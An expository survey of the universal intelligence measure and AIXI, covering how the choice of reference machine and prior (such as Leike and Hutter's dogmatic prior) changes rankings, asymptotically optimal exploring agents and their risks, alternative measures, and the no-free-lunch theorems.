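The most important construction in the paper makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture ξ while the agent keeps to the policy, but gives 0 reward forever once the agent deviates. They call the resulting weights the dogmatic prior, because AIXI conforms to the policy as if to an ideology to avoid losing all future reward.

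The strength of the effect depends on a number ε, which can be as small as one likes. The punishing environment has weight 1/2 and the original mixture has weight ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05. They don't have to add up to 1, since only their ratio affects AIXI's choices. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations and rewards, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for the punishing environment and 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, for the original mixture.

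At any point, AIXI can compare two options:

- If it leaves the policy, it expects nothing from the punishing environment and at most 1 from the original mixture. The total is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.
- If it stays, both parts give the reward that the original mixture expects from the policy.

AIXI therefore stays with any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.1. For example, suppose the left button always pays 0.3 and the right button always pays 1.0. AIXI presses left, learns to expect about 0.3, and keeps pressing left. After a million cycles it knows exactly what the left button pays, but it still assigns the same probability of 0.91 to hell if it presses right. A smaller ε lowers this threshold. With ε = 0.001, AIXI stays with a policy that earns only 0.002.

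Leike and Hutter apply this to some standard tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the policy and earns an average of 1/3, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses among slot machines with unknown odds, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a problematic prior for AIXI.

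### From one dogmatic agent to any ranking

With discounting, an agent that copies another for long enough gets almost the same score. At γ = 0.95, everything after the first 90 cycles makes up less than 1% of the total value. There are only finitely many possible histories of up to 90 cycles, and after each of them, continuing with the policy has a positive expected reward under the original mixture. Leike and Hutter choose ε below the smallest of these expected rewards. AIXI then copies the policy for 90 cycles in every environment, including those that no computer could simulate, so its value always differs from the policy's by less than 0.01.

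Any computable agent can therefore score close to the maximum. AIXI has the highest possible score under its own weights, and with a suitable dogmatic prior it copies the chosen agent, so that agent's score is within 0.01 of the maximum. Leike and Hutter's example is an agent that does nothing, which under such a prior scores almost as high as any agent can.

Some AIXIs therefore also score close to the minimum on an ordinary measure. The lowest score belongs to an agent that minimises its expected reward. That agent is not computable, but a lookup table of its actions for the first 90 cycles is computable and scores within 0.01 of the minimum. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior enforces this table follows it almost perfectly, so it scores within 0.02 of the minimum. This AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own weights, which are very different from those of the measure.

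A lookup table of AIXI's first 90 cycles would likewise score within 0.01 of AIXI, although nobody can compute its entries. Ned Block's imagined conversation machine, which Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent, is also a lookup table.

An even stronger result holds for agents with a finite lifetime. Every deterministic agent, computable or not, has a universal mixture under which its actions are the only optimal ones. This result uses a different machine for each agent, whereas the indifference prior makes all agents equally good on a single machine.

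### Why every agent is Pareto optimal

If one agent dominated another, doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, it would score higher under any choice of positive weights. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent dominates it. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

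The proof is by contradiction. Suppose agent B dominates agent A. Since B earns more than A in some environment, there must be a history that both could have reached, after which they act differently while some rewards are still to come. Another environment can replay that history's observations and rewards, whatever the agent does. After the replay, every reward is 1 if the agent's next action is the one A would take, and 0 otherwise. Both agents earn the same during the replay and A earns more afterwards, so A beats B in this computable environment and B doesn't dominate A.

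The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program needs only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call it a buddy environment, since it rewards its own agent and punishes the rival. For example, if the agent always does nothing and the rival is AIXI, the buddy environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at the first point where the two differ. Leike's thesis extends the proof to agents that choose their actions at random.

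The theorem implies that every agent is Pareto optimal, including the one that minimises its reward, whereas Legg had warned only that many agents might be. It also holds for smaller classes of environments, provided they include all computable environments with a finite number of internal states, because a buddy environment needs only finitely many states.

Combining buddy environments with the mixing result shows that either of two agents can be ranked first if they act differently after some history that both could reach, while later rewards still count. An agent ranks first when its buddy environment has enough of the weight, and the weights are universal in both cases. So without a restriction on the machine, requiring that every computable environment get some weight does not settle any comparison between such agents.

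### Why evidence doesn't correct the prior

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI affects which data it gets, so it may never see the evidence that would correct poor weights. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI could disprove the threat of hell only by leaving the policy and seeing what happens, but the threat keeps it from leaving.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Because early rewards count most, AIXI has to act on what it has learned before it has had time to explore, and at that stage it relies heavily on its prior. Its estimate of the reward it will get from its current policy converges to the truth with near certainty. But it may never learn what other actions would have earned, so it can miss a much better alternative.

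Extreme weights make this worse but are not the only cause. Leike reproduces a theorem by Laurent Orseau that holds for every prior that gives all computable environments some weight. For example, an agent might have a safe button that always pays 0.5 and a second button that starts a long stretch without rewards. The stretch gets longer the later the agent tries the button, and at first it never leads to anything better. An agent that maximises expected reward under its prior eventually stops trying the second button. Another environment looks the same up to that moment, but then changes so that the second button leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent keeps collecting 0.5 and never discovers the change. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", since the agent has decided that its current strategy is good enough.

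Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike wrote in his thesis that the results seriously challenge this claim, because no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. AIXI still gets the top score under its own universal prior, which Genewein and colleagues call the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. They describe that prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary. That description may fit the general preference for short programs, but this preference does not settle the choice of reference machine, which determines which programs are short.

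### How contrived the machines are

These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that a machine someone would choose for ordinary reasons behaves badly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with Υ and accepts Hibbard's result, but it expresses the belief that a fairly simple and natural machine would give sensible scores. The theorems don't contradict that belief. Leike and Hutter themselves regard the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors as unnatural.

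We can make this objection precise by asking how long the interpreters have to be. Leike's thesis gives upper limits on their length for three machines. The third is designed to defeat AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which runs only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overstate the reward they will earn. Leike's machine also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it ever found one, it would output a predicted reward of 2, when the maximum is 1. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves exactly like the original. But Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can never prove that the false prediction won't appear. It therefore approves no programs, however much time it has.

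| Prior | Extra bits to run the contrived machine on the original | Extra bits to run the original machine on the contrived one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(original machine) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(original machine) + K(policy) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(original machine) + K(arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

The last column supports the objection for the indifference prior. For an agent with a lifetime of a million cycles, the machine must add a million bits to every ordinary program, so it is reasonable to call it unnatural. The objection is weaker for the dogmatic prior, because with ε = 0.1, about 4 extra bits are enough to run any ordinary program. In the other direction, the policy and ε add very little if both are simple, as with "always do nothing" and 0.1, and most of the length comes from describing the original machine. Similarly,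 ordinary programs need only eleven extra bits on Hibbard's chess machine, although its description has to include the rules of chess.

However, a 4-bit interpreter doesn't produce the most extreme results. With ε = 0.1, AIXI leaves the policy once the policy's expected reward falls far enough below 0.1, so it soon abandons a do-nothing policy that has earned no reward for a long time. For AIXI to copy the policy in every environment for 90 cycles, ε must be smaller than the reward AIXI expects even after the most discouraging history, and each halving of ε adds a bit to the interpreter. The claim that doing nothing can score close to the maximum may therefore need a much stranger machine than the claim that AIXI can get stuck with a mediocre policy.

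Limiting the length of interpreters also requires an original machine on which to measure that length. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice of machine to an earlier step.

### Where AIXI still succeeds

Some guarantees hold even with a dogmatic prior. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences. Suppose the policy is about to predict a 0 and AIXI has learned that the next bit will almost certainly be 1. Following the policy would earn almost nothing in this cycle, and later rewards don't count, so AIXI has nothing to lose by predicting 1. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too hedonistic to be deterred by any threat of hell. But it cannot plan ahead, so it would fail to climb the playground slide, where the reward comes one cycle after the effort.

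The other exception concerns Markov decision processes, the standard kind of environment in reinforcement learning, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A Markov decision process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter proved that an agent which maximises expected reward over a mixture of ergodic Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states, eventually performs as well as possible in all of them, provided its planning horizon grows without limit.

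As the horizon grows, exploration takes up a smaller share of it. If it takes 1,000 cycles to explore an environment thoroughly, that is half of a horizon of 2,000 cycles but only 0.1% of a horizon of a million. With a fixed horizon the guarantee fails, and Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in ergodic environments. The guarantee also requires that the mixture contain only ergodic environments. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including many with a permanent hell, so the guarantee doesn't apply to AIXI, even when its actual environment is ergodic.

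### A relative measure and an agent that stops learning

Leike and Hutter's results combine two problems with different remedies. One is that Υ depends on the reference machine. This would be true even if every agent learned perfectly, because agents can differ in the actions they must take before learning anything, as in the choice between heaven and hell. The weights then determine which first action counts as intelligent, and learning cannot make up for a wrong guess.

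The other problem is that AIXI can stop learning before it finds a better option. Its behavior in a particular environment doesn't depend on how anyone scores it. In the example where the left button gives a reward of 0.3 and the right button gives 1.0, the dogmatic AIXI misses 0.7 of reward per cycle whichever machine the measure uses.

Agreeing on a reference machine would therefore give every agent a definite score, but Orseau's theorem would still apply to the AIXI that uses that machine. An agent that explores more could avoid getting stuck with the left button, but its Υ would still depend on the machine. A measure that gave most of its weight to environments where exploring leads to hell would rank that agent near the bottom.

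## Attempts to settle or avoid the choice of reference machine

Leike and Hutter's constructions work because the definition of Υ allows any universal machine. Some researchers have looked for a rule that would exclude contrived machines. Others have designed agents that eventually learn well under any universal prior, or have replaced Υ with a measure that doesn't use program lengths. Legg himself has suggested choosing a machine that favours the environments people live in.

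### Looking for a natural machine

A Turing machine's table of rules has an entry for each combination of internal state and tape symbol. Preferring universal machines with few states would exclude any that had the rules of chess built in. But a designer can reduce the number of states by adding symbols. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, or only two symbols if it has enough states. Yurii Rogozhin later built one with 2 states and 18 symbols, and another with 24 states and 2 symbols. Which of these is simpler depends on whether we count states or symbols. Such small machines also need elaborate input formats, which affect how long each program is.

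Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from a standard machine. A limit of 20 bits in each direction would exclude Hibbard's chess machine but would still allow an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million. And as Leike and Hutter objected, someone still has to choose the standard machine.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a standard machine. He starts with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for this string and gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A contrived machine could print the string when its program is 0, and run the rest of the program on the ordinary machine when the first bit is 1. It would also be universal, but would give the string a probability of more than 1/2. Most people would call the second machine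 unnatural, and Müller looked for a mathematical reason to do so.

He noticed that the contrived machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. If machines imitated each other at random, the ordinary machine should therefore appear far more often.

Müller defined a random walk among all universal machines. Giving a machine its first bit of input in effect turns it into another machine, which takes the remaining bits as its own input. Each step of the walk gives the current machine a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, unless only one of them leads to a universal machine, in which case the machine gets that bit. If the share of time spent at each machine converged in the long run, it could serve as that machine's weight. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give probabilities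 that didn't depend on any single machine.

Müller proved that the walk has no long-run shares, because it can drift away forever. His proof uses a machine that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block is all zeros, the machine behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on. Otherwise it moves on to the next, longer block, which in effect makes it a slightly modified copy of itself. Müller compares the machine to a computer virus. The chance of leaving this chain of copies is 1/2 at the first block, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29.

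Smaller families of machines can have long-run shares. In Müller's example, whenever a particular string of bits appears in the input, every machine in the family resets to the same universal machine. The shares then depend on the choice of string and universal machine.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. The strings that machines print stand for things, such as the possible states of a box of gas, and there are many ways to assign strings to things. If we rename all the outputs, every universal machine becomes another universal machine, and the machines imitate each other as easily as before. A method based only on imitation must therefore give a string the same probability as its renamed version. But different renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. For the same reason, the environments can't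 all have equal weights.

Müller concludes that no similar method can completely remove the dependence on the machine. His conclusion is convincing for any method that treats all renamings alike. A method could avoid the problem by treating some ways of naming things as more natural than others, but someone would have to decide which ways are more natural.

### Making the machine symmetric

A more modest aim is to remove particular biases. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. They then start every program with an extra bit that determines whether the signs of its rewards are reversed. As a result, every environment has a counterpart of equal weight in which rewards and punishments are swapped.

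On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, because any lucky gain in one environment is offset by an equal loss in its mirror image. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the same score with a minus sign. Alexander and Hutter accept that intelligence can be negative in this sense. They consider it equally valid to drop the minus sign, since a person who gets every answer wrong on a true–false test must know as much as one who gets them all right. On Υ's original scale from 0 to 1, the corresponding neutral score for an agent that acts at random is 1/2.

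This symmetry affects how specialists score. Deep Blue plays to win whether or not winning earns a reward, so it scores 0 on every symmetric machine, including a symmetric version of Hibbard's chess machine. But if the environment is a long series of games, a chess program that checks whether winning earns a reward, and loses on purpose if it doesn't, would score close to the maximum on the symmetric chess machine even though it can only play chess.

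Alexander and Hutter outline a similar method for action labels. It gives equal weight to an environment where the left button leads to heaven and one where the right button does. If those two environments have almost all the weight, both first moves score about the same, unlike in Leike and Hutter's example.

Any universal machine can be made symmetric in these ways, given a suitable encoding of histories as bits, so symmetry doesn't single out one machine. It also doesn't exclude useless machines. On Leike and Hutter's indifference machine, all agents with a given finite lifetime get the same score. Adding the sign bit keeps their scores equal and makes them all 0, because agents that ignore rewards then score 0.

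Alexander and Hutter add that dependence on the machine could be considered a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This makes Υ a general method for defining measures, with the machine as one of its parameters.

### Agents that keep exploring

Another approach changes the agent instead of choosing a particular reference machine. AIXI can get stuck because it stops exploring before it has corrected its prior. An agent that never completely stopped exploring might eventually do well in its actual environment, whichever universal prior it started with.

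Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two versions of this goal. Both use the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its lifetime does. Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another one time in three. An agent that plays the worse machine only in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on does so seven times in the first million rounds. It meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because it never stops making the mistake.

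No deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all computable environments, at least with computable discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's proof resembles Orseau's argument about AIXI. In an environment where one of two actions gives no reward, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop repeating that action for long runs, because each run lowers the agent's value. It therefore fails in a second environment that looks the same to it, but where a long enough run leads to a larger reward forever.

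Under ordinary discounting, some agents can meet the weak standard, but no deterministic computable agent can. For any such agent, there is a computable environment that works out the agent's next action and rewards only the alternatives. The weak standard is also unachievable for some agents whose planning horizon grows in proportion to their age. To find out whether an option is worthwhile over such a horizon, the agent would repeatedly have to stick with it for about as long as it has already been running.

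Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that randomness makes the strong standard achievable. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t explores about 14 times in the first million cycles. The probability goes to zero, but the agent never stops exploring permanently. Such a fixed schedule could still miss events that become rarer faster than the exploration does. Their agent, Inq, therefore bases its exploration on how much it expects to learn. It considers exploratory plans of every length and is more likely to follow a plan the more it expects that plan to change its beliefs. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration fades as the agent learns.

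This guarantee, which AIXI lacks, holds for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight, including the dogmatic prior, as long as the agent doesn't become ever more far-sighted.

BayesExp, an earlier agent, meets the weak standard in a similar way. It explores in bursts whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. Otherwise it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does.

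Thompson sampling also meets the weak standard. The agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Then it updates its beliefs and picks again.

Thompson sampling helps with the dogmatic prior. In the earlier example, AIXI never tried the right button, which gives more reward, because it assigned a probability of 0.91 to an environment that would punish it forever for doing so. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs picks an environment without this punishment about 9% of the time. In some of those environments the right button gives more reward, so the agent eventually presses it. The reward it receives rules out the punishing environment, and the agent can keep pressing right.

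Leike also proved that in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes, the regret of a Thompson sampling agent grows more slowly than time. Regret is the total reward the agent has lost compared with the best policy, so its average loss per cycle goes to zero.

All these results concern long-run behaviour, and they give no limit on how long an agent takes to reach it. They also don't make Υ any less dependent on the reference machine. Consider an agent that follows an arbitrary table of actions for its first 90 cycles and then switches to Inq. It is strongly asymptotically optimal, because that standard depends only on later behaviour. But with a discount factor of 0.95, the first 90 cycles make up about 99% of its value, so its Υ depends almost entirely on the table. One asymptotically optimal agent can therefore score near the maximum on a given machine while another scores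 near the minimum.

### The price of trying everything

The standard compares an agent with the best it could do from its current position. If the agent has fallen into a permanent trap where no policy earns any reward, the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable when learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could even meet the weak standard by heading for such traps. They also point out that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

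Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed how serious this problem is in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 every possible event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or eventually moves out of its reach. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If destruction moves out of reach, they call the agent incapacitated, because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world can always find some way to destroy itself.

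The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must repeat every simple course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. Suppose the agent has jumped off a cliff ten times and survived with poor rewards. Some computable environment matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh jump. If the agent never jumped again, it would fail in that environment, and it has to succeed in every computable environment. The same reasoning applies after any number of jumps.

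If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly less strict, because it allows opportunities for destruction to remain if they become rare enough. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way, even in environments that offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

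One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, even though he might be missing out on something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test such possibilities.

These results make AIXI's reluctance to explore look more sensible. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of about 0.59, which is better than always playing safe. But if the agent tries it in cycle 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to stop exploring, though it may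 be giving up a permanent reward of 1.

How much risk an agent should accept depends on how likely disaster is compared with an undiscovered reward. Before the agent has relevant evidence, those probabilities can come only from its prior. An agent guaranteed to overcome any prior has to test even the possibilities that it should avoid under a reasonable prior.

Reinforcement learning researchers often avoid the problem by considering only environments where every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues think this may have misdirected the field, because an algorithm that relies on the assumption can fail catastrophically where it doesn't hold. They propose an agent called Mentee. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. Otherwise it maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. In the long run, Mentee performs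 at least as well as the mentor and almost never lets the mentor choose. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

Mentee's guarantee is weaker, because it is only guaranteed to match a particular mentor, not the best possible agent. The mentor must also be trustworthy in the situations that matter, so Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. Someone must therefore choose a mentor instead of a prior, but people know far more about pilots and surgeons than about universal Turing machines.

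### Replacing the measure

In 2011 Hibbard proposed a measure that reverses the emphasis on simple environments. The agent plays a guessing game against programs whose objective is to be unpredictable, grouped into levels by how much computing time they may use. The agent's score is the highest level it can beat, so success in easy environments can't make up for failure in hard ones. But the measure uses only one kind of contest, and the score depends on how the levels are spaced. Hibbard and Alexander later described Hibbard's scale as somewhat arbitrary.

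Michael Timothy Bennett questions the preference for short descriptions itself. He argues that an agent should choose the weakest hypothesis that explains its evidence, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. The weakest hypothesis may not be the shortest. For example, "the bus comes at any time except 3:07, 4:12 or 5:45" is longer than "the bus comes at noon" but rules out far fewer times. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised to new cases between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest ones.

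Bennett also proved that no other rule does at least as well in all tasks and better in some, but his proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He can assume this because his set of tasks is finite, built from a finite vocabulary. The vocabulary determines which tasks exist and how many possibilities each hypothesis excludes. Bennett's approach therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of vocabulary and equal weights for its tasks.

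In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander drops numerical weights. He treats the comparison of two agents as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the size of the difference. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with finitely many voters, any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator, which here would mean that a single environment decides every comparison.

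With infinitely many voters, other rules exist. Each is based on an ultrafilter, which specifies the groups of environments whose agreement is enough to win. Exactly one of any group and its complement wins, and the overlap of two winning groups also wins. If there is no dictator, no finite group can win. The environments with up to 100 bits, which nearly determine an agent's Υ, would therefore not affect the result, but neither would any other finite group, including all the environments people have ever encountered.

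This approach still leaves a free choice of the list of environments and the ultrafilter. Suppose agent A beats agent B in infinitely many environments on the list and loses to B in infinitely many others. Then some ultrafilters without a dictator rank A first and others rank B first. If the list contains every computable environment, this applies to any two agents whose difference in behaviour can affect their rewards, because there are infinitely many variants of the buddy environments that Leike and Hutter used. Changing the ultrafilter can therefore reverse as many rankings as changing the reference machine can. The ultrafilter is also harder to discuss, because suitable ultrafilters have been proved to exist but can't be written down. Alexander calls the ultrafilter a convenient catch-all for hidden parameters of intelligence, such as attitudes to risk.

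AIXI treats its own decisions as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which Hutter co-authored, instead makes the agent part of a larger whole, called a universe, and has it predict its own actions along with its observations. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, two copies might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by betraying the other if their choices were independent.

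This addresses a different weakness of AIXI from the one Leike and Hutter found. The agent still starts from a prior that favours universes with short programs, and program length depends on the reference machine. The theory's measure of similarity also depends on the machine. It is roughly the number of bits saved by describing an agent and its environment together instead of separately. The paper proves that pairs can be arbitrarily similar on every universal machine, so no such prior treats agents and environments as independent. But whether two particular agents count as similar can depend on the machine.

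In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen looks for a definition that can be used to compare people with AI systems without using program lengths. He rates six existing definitions by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness for further research, and simplicity. The definition of intelligence as the ability to predict does well but doesn't explain how predictions lead to successful behaviour. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

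To turn this into a score, someone must decide which predictions to test and what counts as a benefit. A meteorologist and a poker player are good at predicting different things, and a test made up mostly of card games would favour the poker player. Deciding how much each kind of prediction counts raises the same problem as weighting environments.

Chen's use of Carnap suggests a different way to judge all these proposals. Carnap held that an exact concept that replaces a vague everyday one can be more or less satisfactory for its purpose, but not right or wrong. By that standard, a measure may contain a free choice if whoever makes the choice has a good reason for it.

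### Taking human life as the reference point

Legg has come to a similar view. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said the reference machine is a free parameter of universal intelligence and "sort of an unresolved part of the whole problem". He still thought the theory had helped clarify the idea of intelligence as the ability to perform well across many domains.

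Since the reference machine is a free parameter, Legg considers it most natural to ask what kind of intelligence is meaningful to people. His answer is human intelligence in a human-like environment. We know this kind of intelligence is possible and powerful because it has profoundly changed the world. A machine that matched it would transform the economy, since it could do people's cognitive work. Legg suggests that one could choose a reference machine that emphasises the kinds of environments we live in over abstract mathematical ones.

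Hibbard showed that a universal machine can give any chosen environment about half the weight, and the same method works for a mixture of environments drawn from human life. Hibbard presented this freedom as a flaw in the definition, but it can also be used to adapt the definition to a purpose. Legg and Hutter claimed in 2007 that their measure was free of subjective criteria and in no way centred on humans, but that claim would not hold for a measure adapted in this way.

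Legg doesn't propose to calculate Υ on such a machine in practice. He defines artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He told Patel that he would test for it with a broad set of tasks with known human results, then have people search for other tasks that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they made an effort and found none, he would conclude that the machine had probably reached human level.

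This test avoids part of the weighting problem. A machine that does at least as well as people on every task in the set does at least as well on average, whatever the weights. The search for failures also makes the result less dependent on which tasks the testers first thought of. But the test can't rank two machines that fail at different tasks, and it leaves out tasks that people can't do, however valuable. It still depends on a class of environments, defined by what people can do.

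Scoring machines below or above that level would require weights for the parts of human life, which the phrase "the environments we live in" doesn't supply. A farmer, an accountant and a general all live in human environments, but they spend their time on different problems against different opponents. Weighting by hours would favour routine work and household tasks, while weighting by income would favour the skills that employers pay for. Neither would give much weight to rare events such as wars and elections, which can affect who holds power more than years of ordinary work do. Another proposal, the Darwin–Wallace distribution, would take the weights from the evolution of interacting agents.

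Neither the embedded theory that Hutter co-wrote in 2025 nor the Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote in 2026 settles on a reference machine.

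## No-free-lunch theorems and the dispute over whether humans are general

Unequal weights favour some agents over others. The problems in any finite class can instead be weighted equally, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that every agent then gets the same score. Critics of the idea of general intelligence often cite these theorems, so it matters how much the result depends on the equal weights.

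### The two theorems

Suppose all eight three-bit strings are equally likely, and an agent sees the first two bits and has to predict the third. Whatever the first two bits are, two strings remain possible, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. There are four possible beginnings, so every rule is right for exactly four of the eight strings. A rule that repeats the second bit succeeds with 000, 011, 100 and 111, and a rule that predicts the opposite succeeds with the other four. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example of the same size, in which eight learning situations each have a probability of 1/8 and every algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

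The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996 for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. A target function assigns each of a finite set of inputs its correct label from a finite set of labels. The program is given the labels of some inputs, called the training set, and predicts the rest. Wolpert showed that if all target functions are equally likely, then for any training set, every program has the same expected error rate on the inputs outside it. With two labels, this rate is 1/2. The rate excludes inputs in the training set because a program can memorise their labels.

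Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. An objective function gives a value to each of finitely many points. A search program inspects one new point at a time and can use the values found so far to choose the next. The theorem states that after any given number of inspections, every program has the same average performance over all objective functions, for any measure of performance based on the values found. For example, if each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, even if they choose the second box based on what was in the first.

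Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a program that always heads uphill is as good at finding a low point as one that heads downhill, when performance is averaged over all objective functions. Any advantage a program has on some problems is offset by worse performance on the others.

The tie disappears when the weights change. Suppose 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4 because they are simpler, and the other six strings each have probability 1/12. The rule that repeats the second bit is then right with probability 2/3, and the opposite rule with probability 1/3. Υ also gives simple environments more weight, so the theorems don't apply to it.

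But unequal weights do not necessarily favour sensible rules. If 001 and 110 have probability 1/4 instead, the opposite rule wins by the same margin. Leike and Hutter's indifference machine restores the tie under a universal prior by scrambling the agent's actions with equally likely keys. Wolpert similarly argues that showing the world isn't uniform does not establish which algorithm to use, though he never offered the uniform average as a description of the world. The algorithms tie again if one averages equally over all possible sets of weights. When Lattimore and Hutter used the universal prior to argue against the theorem, Wolpert replied that they had simply assumed a prior that favours short programs.

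### Whether real problems resemble the uniform average

Under a uniform average, past observations do not help predict the next one. Someone who has seen a million ones in a row should still consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show how strong the assumption of uniformity is, then tests whether real data look as if they came from a uniform distribution.

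Goldblum and colleagues' test relies on the fact that few strings can be compressed much. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, including the decompression program. If the reviews had been a uniformly random file, the chance of compressing them this far would have been less than 1 in 10 to the power 1,292,913,987.

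Some of this compression might only reflect a wasteful file format. To check, the researchers shuffled the data and compressed it again. The shuffled reviews took up 836.7 megabytes, more than twice as much as before, so most of the regularity in the text lies in its order. The shuffled speech took up 9.69 gigabytes, so its order saves only about 14%.

The choice of reference machine makes little difference to files this large, so we can reject the uniform distribution without settling which machine to use. But rejecting it doesn't determine which unequal weights should replace it.

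Wolpert's theorem is about labels, however, and compressible inputs could still have random labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore compressed labels as well. A model that predicts labels better than chance can be used to compress them, because the file then needs to contain only the model and corrections to its predictions. This method compressed the labels in most of their tabular datasets and in standard sets of labelled photographs. Conversely, they proved that if the labels are uniformly random and numerous enough, then with high probability no model of limited size can predict them noticeably better than guessing.

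They then asked whether data from different subjects share the same kind of regularity. They took tables on topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, but the order of columns in such a table has no meaning. The network still predicted the labels well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

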